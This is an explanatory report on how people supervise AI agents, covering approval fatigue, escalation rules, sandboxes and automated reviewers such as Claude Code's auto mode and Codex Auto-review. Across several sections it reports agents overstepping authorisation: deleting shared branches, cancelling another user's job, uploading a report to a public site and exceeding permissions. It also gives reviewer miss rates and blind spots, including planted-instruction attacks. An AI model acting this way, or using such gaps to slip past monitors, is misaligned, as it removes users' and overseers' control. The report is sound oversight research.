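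*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 unpaid volunteers on 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and they approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Some of these requests were impossible to judge from the prompt alone. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from invoice data the user had said not to send.

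Another 20 volunteers also saw the restriction and the agent's earlier steps, with the relevant ones linked to the request. They approved 24.2% of the bad requests. Missing information seems to explain a good part of the failures with the conventional prompt, though the groups were small and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The volunteers with more information took about 33 seconds over a typical decision, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt, so a supervisor at that slower pace could handle only about half as many agents.

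| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests people stopped | Harmless requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% | not given |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

People caught far fewer bad requests in the study where those requests were rarest. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different people, tasks and kinds of bad request. In all three, people dealt with a single agent or a single sequence of requests, so none of the studies tested people switching among a dozen agents while a queue built up.

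Someone who wants to know why a particular supervisor misses bad requests can change one condition at a time. A break should help if the supervisor is tired, and a fuller prompt should help if the current one leaves out needed information. If the supervisor trusts the agent too much, seeing a few of its mistakes may help. None of these changes will help much if the supervisor no longer understands the work well enough to recognise a mistake.

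### When bad requests are rare

In the classic experiments on rarity, people search pictures for a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise describes a four-fold rise in misses in simulated airport baggage screening.

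The difference was even larger in a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, disputed the explanation. They argued that people who have said "no" hundreds of times get into a rhythm and press the key before they can stop themselves, even when they have seen the target. When people could correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes. People reviewing agents' requests probably make similar slips, and a few seconds to withdraw an approval would let them catch some.

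But slips explain only part of the rarity effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and list several remedies that failed to remove it. Filming people as they searched improved their overall detection but didn't remove the effect, and neither did making them wait before answering. Adding pictures with known targets did help, but only when those targets closely resembled the real ones.

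For agents, this means a supervisor's miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, may rise as the agents improve. That doesn't make better agents more dangerous overall, because there are fewer harmful requests to miss. In 1,000 pictures, a 7% miss rate with 500 targets means 35 misses, while a 30% miss rate with ten targets means three. But reviewing becomes much less productive, since a person now looks through 1,000 pictures to find seven targets. A firm that tests its supervisors on a batch in which half the requests are harmful will also probably overestimate how well they do on an ordinary day.

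All this is an inference from searching pictures to reading requests, because none of the three agent experiments isolated the effect of rarity. One comparison in Yan's study hints that the inference has limits. In a second group, a model automatically let eight harmless actions through and sent people only the other ten requests, seven of which were overreach. These people approved 46% of the overreach, against 40% in the group that saw all 18 requests. Making bad requests more common did not make people stricter here, but Yan didn't design the study to isolate that effect. Bad requests were also very common in both groups compared with targets in the picture searches.

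### Clinicians and repeated alerts

Doctors and nurses have dealt with a similar stream of interruptions for years. Their software warns them that two drugs interact, or reminds them that a patient is due for a vaccine, and they can accept or override the advice. Overriding it, like approving an agent's request without reading it, is the quickest way to get on with the job.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York City. The records contained more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

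Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% drop in their acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in this share. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time.

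Ancker and colleagues also tested two common beliefs about fatigue and found no support for either. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year didn't accept fewer reminders, and clinicians didn't gradually become less responsive to a new reminder. The researchers followed six reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

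The clinicians seem to have reacted to clutter rather than to their total workload. This doesn't contradict the fall that Anthropic saw within a session, because a person can tire over 50 prompts and start fresh the next morning. If people who supervise agents react as the clinicians did, a supervisor who gets 40 varied and sensible requests may judge them better than one who gets the same request to run a test 40 times. Timing may matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

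The clinical figures, though, measure how often clinicians accepted alerts, not how often their decisions were correct. Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, such as information about the patient that the software lacks. Ancker and colleagues didn't review individual decisions, so their study can't show that more reminders led to more mistakes. They also observed clinicians in their usual working conditions, and those who received many reminders may have differed from the rest in other ways.

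### Trusting the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can affect people who aren't tired, so it could explain some of the approvals early in the session, when 83% of testers approved a dangerous command. A person who has given the agent a job, and perhaps watched it do the first part well, is inclined to assume that the next command has a purpose.

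In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, in which an attacker had turned the agent against its user. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, where the attacker might have hidden instructions in a CV to make the agent recommend the wrong person. Very few participants noticed, although most had felt confident that they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues suggest that once people delegate a task, they focus on whether it is done rather than whether it is safe.

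In ordinary work, people who trust an agent tend to take shortcuts when checking its output. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Relying on tests is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can read everything and a test that a developer understands is better than a glance at a thousand lines, but it fails when the tests don't cover the mistake. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Interviews can establish that people take such shortcuts, but not how often they miss something as a result.

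Outside a laboratory, the effect of trusting the agent is also hard to separate from the effect of bad requests being rare. A supervisor who has approved 999 good requests has learned that bad ones are rare and that the agent is reliable, and both beliefs make the next approval quicker.

### Losing the skills that checking needs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. Operators still have to handle the cases the system can't manage, so they face the hardest decisions when they are out of practice.

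A finance clerk who pays invoices by hand learns who the suppliers are, what they usually charge and where they bank. After a year of letting agents pay the routine invoices, the clerk sees only the exceptions. The clerk no longer notices when a supplier's bank account has changed, because they haven't seen the usual one for months. A clerk hired after the agents were introduced may never learn these details.

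Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening with AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can take them in, so the person falls back on quick judgements and stops doing the work that would keep their knowledge fresh, which makes the next judgement worse. Mitchell and colleagues add that a company may train its agents on users' approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next supervisors even less likely to look closely.

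Their article is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no measurements of its own. The support for its steps is uneven. For skill loss, it relies on studies of people using automation and AI in other kinds of work, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising agents. For agents, it relies largely on developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi is an author of both papers. *Hedwig* (2026) adds a little separate support: 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named losing their understanding of their own code as a leading concern. That finding doesn't measure whether they lost understanding, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

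The phrase also blames oversight for a loss of skill that may come from not doing the work. A clerk who rings suppliers and reads contracts before approving payments is still practising the skill, which may slow its decline. A clerk who approves without looking is most at risk, but would probably lose the skill just as fast if the agents never asked for approval.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, which means following a plan with many steps as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to follow such plans.

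The experiments on agents can't show whether supervisors lose skill over time, because they tested people in single sessions, and those of Yan and Hossain and colleagues took less than half an hour. A night's rest may cure tiredness, but it won't remind a clerk how a supplier normally behaves. To measure that loss of knowledge, a firm could have its clerks check a batch of invoices unaided before the agents arrive and again a year later, and compare their results with those of clerks who kept paying invoices by hand.

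## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

People who review agents' requests catch only some of the bad ones, and probably fewer as the requests pile up. A firm therefore has to choose which actions need a person's attention, which can go ahead without it, and which no agent should take at all. With an escalation rule, the firm can make that choice in advance, before anyone is tired or in a hurry. The rule needs criteria that separate actions like paying an invoice from actions like correcting a spelling mistake.

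### Four questions about an action

Most published rules start with whether anyone can undo the action. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, requires approval for irreversible steps such as deleting a database or transferring funds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever made the change must be able to reverse it without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A clerk who pays a supplier has a record of the payment but needs the supplier or the bank to return the money, so the payment fails the second condition. An email to a customer fails the third once it arrives.

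Undoing an action can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, they recovered the original text but lost the later edits. An action that is easy to reverse at first may therefore become hard to reverse once other people have built on it.

People can also disagree about the answer. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, ranging from tools that only read information to tools that send it to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. Some differences came from unsettled questions of definition, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider happens to see a change. A firm will have to settle the same questions before its managers can apply the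 rule consistently.

The second question is how much the action could affect. Anthropic graded the harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. How much an action affects is separate from whether anyone can undo it. A shop can switch its website back on after an hour, but it has still lost an hour's sales.

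An action may also go beyond what anyone authorised, even if it relates to the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic treats anything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

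The last question is whether the action reaches outsiders, which often depends on the destination rather than the command. Publishing code to a team's private repository is routine, but publishing the same code to a public one is a leak. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead.

Two actions that are harmless separately can also leak information together, for example when an agent reads a confidential file and then posts a summary. A rule that checks one action at a time will miss such pairs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) tells reviewers to look for pairs of permitted tools that together disclose more than the task requires, and says this is one of the two checks that most current systems would fail.

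### Five actions and what to do with them

The table applies the four questions to five actions. The answers are judgements about a typical firm, and some would change with the circumstances.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How much could it affect? | Did anyone authorise it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft in the project folder | Yes, from a saved version | One file | Yes, it is the task | No | Go ahead |
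| Delete old branches on a shared server | Only if a copy survives | Colleagues' unfinished work | Unclear | No | Ask which ones |
| Email a price to a customer | No | Usually one sale | Only if the task included sending it | Yes | Ask, unless the price is on an agreed list |
| Pay a £60,000 invoice | Only with outside help | £60,000 | Not if the agent's limit is £50,000 | Yes | Ask |
| Delete a production database | Only from a working backup | Every customer | Almost never | Customers lose the service | Block |

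The last row says "block" because a person who really wants to delete a live database can do it themselves instead of approving an agent's request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the rules in this order: block what is forbidden, allow what is low-risk, and send everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated then goes to the supervisor by default. The paper warns that overly coarse categories stop safe actions and overly fine ones become a burden to maintain.

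A careful rule won't necessarily produce fewer approval requests than a simple one. Waghmare and Sufi applied a careful rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, or at more than one in five actions. A simple rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped 1,895 times. In a separate set of runs, the careful rule caught all 29 actions linked to attacks, while the simple rule caught 18. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out.

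By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The two figures cover different kinds of work and use different definitions, since Waghmare and Sufi's rule also stopped some actions that people could largely put right. Before switching on a rule, a firm would do better to run a draft of it over a week of its own logs and count the approval requests than to rely on either figure.

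### When a review pays for itself

For the actions between "go ahead" and "block", the decision comes down to whether a person's review is worth what it costs. Ask a person when

chance of harm × loss × chance that the person catches it > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and reviewing it takes two minutes of someone who earns $60 an hour, so each review costs $2. Without review, the expected loss is $20 per action. Review reduces that loss by the share of harmful actions the reviewer would catch.

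| Chance that the person catches the harm | Expected benefit of a review | Benefit minus the $2 cost | Lowest chance of harm at which the review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20.00 | $18.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | $16.00 | $14.00 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 13.6% | $2.72 | $0.72 | 1 in 1,360 |
| 5% | $1.00 | −$1.00 | 1 in 500 |

The two lowest catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts, and the 80% is assumed for an attentive reviewer. At a 5% catch rate, the review costs twice what it saves. With these figures, a person has to catch at least 10% of harmful actions for the review to be worth having.

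DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule without the catch rate. In their version, an agent should ask whenever its confidence that it is right falls below

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

With a $2 review and a $20,000 error, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure. The formula treats the person's answer as correct, as in the first row of the table. If the supervisor catches 13.6% of harmful actions, an agent using the formula would send many requests that cost more to review than the review saves.

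Even if a review costs more than it saves, that doesn't justify allowing the action, because the $20 expected loss is still there. A review with a 13.6% catch rate would still leave $17.28 of it. Reducing the loss itself may be cheaper. If a backup cuts the damage from $20,000 to $200, the expected loss falls to 20 cents, and a $2 review would cost more than it could save. If the damage were instead $2 million, the same review would save $100 even at a 5% catch rate. But $1,900 of the $2,000 expected loss would remain, which is a good argument for blocking the action.

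Asking for approval also costs more than the reviewer's wages, because people sometimes refuse harmless requests. In Yan's experiment, they refused about 6% of them. If each mistaken refusal wasted $10 of work, that would add about 60 cents to the average cost of a review and use up most of the 72-cent gain at a 13.6% catch rate. Any time the agent sits idle waiting for an answer adds to the cost.

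The chance of harm is the hardest figure to estimate, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent has taken the same kind of action 5,000 times without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a review that catches 80% of harmful actions would save several times what it costs. The formula also uses averages, which suit small, recurring losses. If a single loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should be more cautious than the formula suggests.

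### When extra requests make the reviewer worse

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats the catch rate as fixed. If people check less carefully as requests pile up, each new request also makes them a little worse at checking the others. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how this would affect an escalation rule.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled each one as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulation let actions below a cut-off score go ahead and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. Turan then varied the cut-off to see how many dangerous actions got through, either because they scored below it or because the reviewer missed them.

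The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the bottom at the 65th review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
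|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds to three quarters of the actions. When Turan left fatigue out of the calculation and counted a missed danger as far worse than a false alarm, the rule that scored best was to send nearly everything.

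Turan's study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The curve also overrates fresh reviewers, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

The safest rates shouldn't be applied to office work. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, about two thirds, so a rule that sorts actions well can send 64% of them to a person without including many harmless ones. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in a thousand is harmful, the safest rate would probably be far lower.

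The result also depends on the 20% floor, which means that even an exhausted reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, while automatic approval stops none. Anthropic's testers did worse than this floor on average. Because of the floor, the safest rule with a capacity of ten still sends 80 actions to a reviewer who is fully reliable for only ten of them.

Turan also tried to measure whether reviewers agree on what is risky. The three reviewers were personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. This suggests that instructions about risk tolerance change a model's labels a lot, but it can't show how much real supervisors would disagree.

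The simulation is still a useful reminder to count how each request affects the review of the others. Suppose a supervisor reviews ten risky requests a day, each with an expected loss of $20, and prevents 80% of that loss. If 30 extra routine requests lowered that to 70%, the firm would lose another $20 a day. That is about 67 cents for each routine request, on top of the $2 cost of reviewing it. A real firm would have to measure the drop, because nobody has yet fitted Turan's curve to people reviewing agents.

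### Standing permissions and how they widen

The simplest way to reduce approval requests is to allow a type of action once, in advance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives an example from a system where coding agents help run scientific computing jobs. An agent can read logs and edit files inside the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because changing the wrong settings file could widen the agent's permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

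These permissions are narrow because they specify both an action and a place. Claude Code's auto mode also allows edits inside the project without a check, since programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can review the changes.

Users who write their own permissions are often less careful. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is about as permissive as the first, because a short Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about a quarter or nearly half of users had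 in effect allowed everything.

A programmer who is tired of approving the same Python test might allow all Python commands to stop the prompts. The programmer meant to allow one test, but the rule covers every Python program the agent might write. Nothing later reminds them to narrow it, and Anthropic reports that the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to reformat code, but the broad rules return when the user switches to another mode. A firm could also make permissions expire after a month, so that someone has to decide again.

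Stricter escalation rules wouldn't affect the quarter of interactive sessions that start with permission checks off, though some of these users may be supervising in another way. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for someone running one agent, but much less reassuring for someone running twenty, who can't watch them all.

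### Sandboxes and spending limits

A sandbox makes many permission requests unnecessary, because commands inside it can reach only certain files and internet addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. If the agents in the earlier example, which each asked twice an hour, asked 84% less often, one supervisor could handle up to 125 agents instead of 20, or fewer than 125 if the remaining requests took longer to answer. Anthropic doesn't describe how it measured the reduction or how often the sandboxed agents still caused harm.

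A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network to work well. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and an agent with access to all files can change the ones that keep it inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even with both limits, a sandbox reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. Any permitted connection can still leak data, and an agent that can write to the project folder can still damage the files in it.

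Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Every new tool needs its own settings, and some jobs need the access that the sandbox removes. A user who finds this tiresome may turn the sandbox off, and then either face the original approval prompts again or work with none.

A spending limit does a similar job for actions that cost money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one in a general rule that an agent should ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above what the agent may spend alone. Any one of these is enough, so a cheap action that nobody can undo still goes to a person. The guide doesn't suggest a limit, which would depend on the firm.

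A firm that limits single payments also needs to limit the daily total, because an agent that may pay up to £50,000 at a time could otherwise pay ten invoices of £49,000 without asking anyone. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, recommends predicting what an agent will use and stepping in before it exceeds a limit, because afterwards the money may already be gone. He also argues for enforcing the most important limits in a small, separate piece of software, so that they hold whatever the agent does. For the finance clerk, this software could be the bank's own payment controls.

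### Agents that ask when unsure

Rules written in advance can't cover every situation, so many designs also rely on agents to notice when they need help. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

Claude most often made these stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% were to get approval before an action, so most had little to do with danger. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and Claude itself categorized the reasons for stopping. The study therefore shows that the agent asks more when the work is harder, but not that it asks when it is about to make a mistake.

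Some evidence suggests that models are poor judges of which decisions to pass to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. After each prediction, the model could act on it or pass the case to a person. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the model's behaviour implied that it overestimated its own accuracy.

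The models also differed widely in how readily they escalated decisions to a person, even when the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was as likely to escalate as to act when accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91%. A firm that swaps one model for another could change its supervisors' workload without changing the escalation rule.

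Models chose better between acting and asking when told how serious a mistake would be, especially when they could also reason for longer. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 64.7% of the time at first and 87.1% of the time with both changes. But the models received an accuracy figure that an agent at work would have to estimate for itself. The tests used yes-or-no predictions, and the models are no longer the strongest, so newer agents may do better. A firm can check its own agents by comparing how often they ask with how often they turn out to be wrong.

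An agent that judges its own uncertainty well can still ask too often if it ignores the other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one manager. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase, and can either search old records for it or ask the manager. Suppose two agents are stuck, and each day of delay costs $4 for one and $1 for the other. The manager is free to answer one question on half of all days. If the manager answers the $4 agent first, the other waits two extra days on average, which costs $2. Agents that left such costs out of their decisions tended to ask too much and search too little.

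Wang and colleagues' method, which includes these costs, reduced them by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask, across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. It doesn't always lead to fewer questions, so a low number of questions isn't by itself a sign of a well-designed agent. An agent with other work can be right to ask at once, because the answer may arrive while it is working, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may do better to search the records first. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent was given other work.

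The model assumes that the manager always answers correctly, however many questions arrive. If answers get worse as questions pile up, each question harms the others more than the model allows for, and agents should search longer before they ask.

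## Letting another model answer routine requests

Even a good escalation rule can leave more approval requests than a supervisor has time to read. Coding tools now pass many of them to an automated reviewer instead. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one in the spring of 2026, and both have published error rates.

### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, allows many actions without review. A fixed rule allows reading and searching files, which change nothing, and any action the user has approved through a narrow standing permission. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and attempts to start further agents.

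The model checks an action in two steps. It first gives only a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first step, so the slower second step adds little delay overall.

The reviewer checks each action against more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a required review. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. The list of trusted systems starts with only the project's own code repository, and a firm can add its own servers and services.

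Anthropic shows the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. The explanations might persuade the reviewer that the user had implicitly agreed, and the results could include a web page or file with instructions meant to mislead the reviewer. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer lacks the context to determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent when it finds any.

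When one agent hands work to another, the reviewer checks the assignment first, because the second agent will treat the first one's instructions as if they came from the user. The reviewer also checks the second agent's record when the work comes back, but can then only attach a warning.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job without trying to bypass the block. It may also ask the user for permission. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running in a mode where it can't ask anyone, the program stops.

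Users and firms can set rules that apply regardless of the reviewing model's decision. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if they mark a type of action "ask", Claude Code requests a person's approval even in auto mode. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published three tests of the reviewer in March 2026. One used 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Another used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the third used 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

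| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real actions stopped (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions let through (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks let through (misses) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. It can't reduce the misses, because it reviews only actions that the fast check has flagged and can only let them through. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for a tool whose users might otherwise turn off every check. A firm whose agents make payments might prefer to use the fast check alone, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

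The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Two hundred agents for an hour

These percentages are easier to judge when applied to a whole fleet. Suppose 200 agents each take 50 actions an hour that need checking, so the reviewer makes 10,000 checks an hour. Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that Anthropic's two error rates apply to this fleet. The rate of harmful actions is the least certain of these assumptions.

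The reviewer then stops about 40 harmless actions an hour. On average, one harmful action comes up each hour. The reviewer misses 17% of these, so one gets through about every six hours, compared with every hour if there were no reviewer. If the true miss rate is 9%, the interval is about 11 hours, and if it is 30%, the interval is a little over three hours. A firm would need 14 people working without a break to do the same checking, even if they spent only five seconds on each request.

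In this example, the reviewer stops about 41 actions an hour, and fewer than one of them is harmful, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. A supervisor who looked into each refusal would soon learn that nearly all of them are wrong, and might start overriding the reviewer out of habit. People have the same problem with any rare target, but here it arises when they check refusals rather than the original requests.

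The average also doesn't show whether the misses are spread out or clustered. It is less informative when agents' mistakes are related, and 200 agents working from the same vague instruction may all misread it in the same way. The firm could go a week without a harmful action and then have dozens in an afternoon.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs no approval for anything the sandbox allows. It has to ask before doing anything else, such as reaching a blocked website or writing to a folder outside the sandbox. With Auto-review turned on, a second Codex agent answers most of those requests.

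*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

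OpenAI reports that sessions generally stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In the earlier example, where each agent made two requests an hour, one person could then supervise up to 4,000 agents instead of 20, if the remaining requests took no longer to answer. With that many agents, the person would in effect be supervising the reviewing model rather than the agents.

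Codex's reviewer sees more than Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that it typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. When Anthropic showed its own reviewer the agent's messages and results, the reviewer performed worse on overreaching actions. That doesn't prove OpenAI's choice is wrong, because the two reviewers use different models and instructions.

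The two systems also differ in what they send back to people.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrow standing permissions | Anything the sandbox and its rules allow |
| After one refusal | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | Manual approval returns after three in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews |
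| Always goes to a person | Actions marked "ask" | Permission to operate other apps on the computer |

Claude Code and Codex limit repeated refusals in ways that have different effects in a long session. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent in Claude Code would get 20 false alarms in about 5,000 checked actions, or 100 hours of work at 50 checked actions an hour. It would then return to a person even though it had done nothing wrong. Codex counts refusals over a moving window within one turn, so occasional false alarms shouldn't build up in this way.

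A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account and can still refuse. This makes habitual overriding less dangerous, since one careless click doesn't approve similar actions later.

OpenAI's Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real boundary-crossing requests that users had approved, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if those users were right. It missed 9.7% of invented overreaching actions and 0.7% of invented attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The miss rate for attacks rises to 9.8% when deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough to block. These results don't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's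 17% figure came from real cases rather than invented ones.

### Tests by other people

Independent tests give worse results, partly because researchers designed them to be hard. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance jobs, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services, and left many vague about what the agent was allowed to act on. Permitted targets appeared alongside very similar forbidden ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission.

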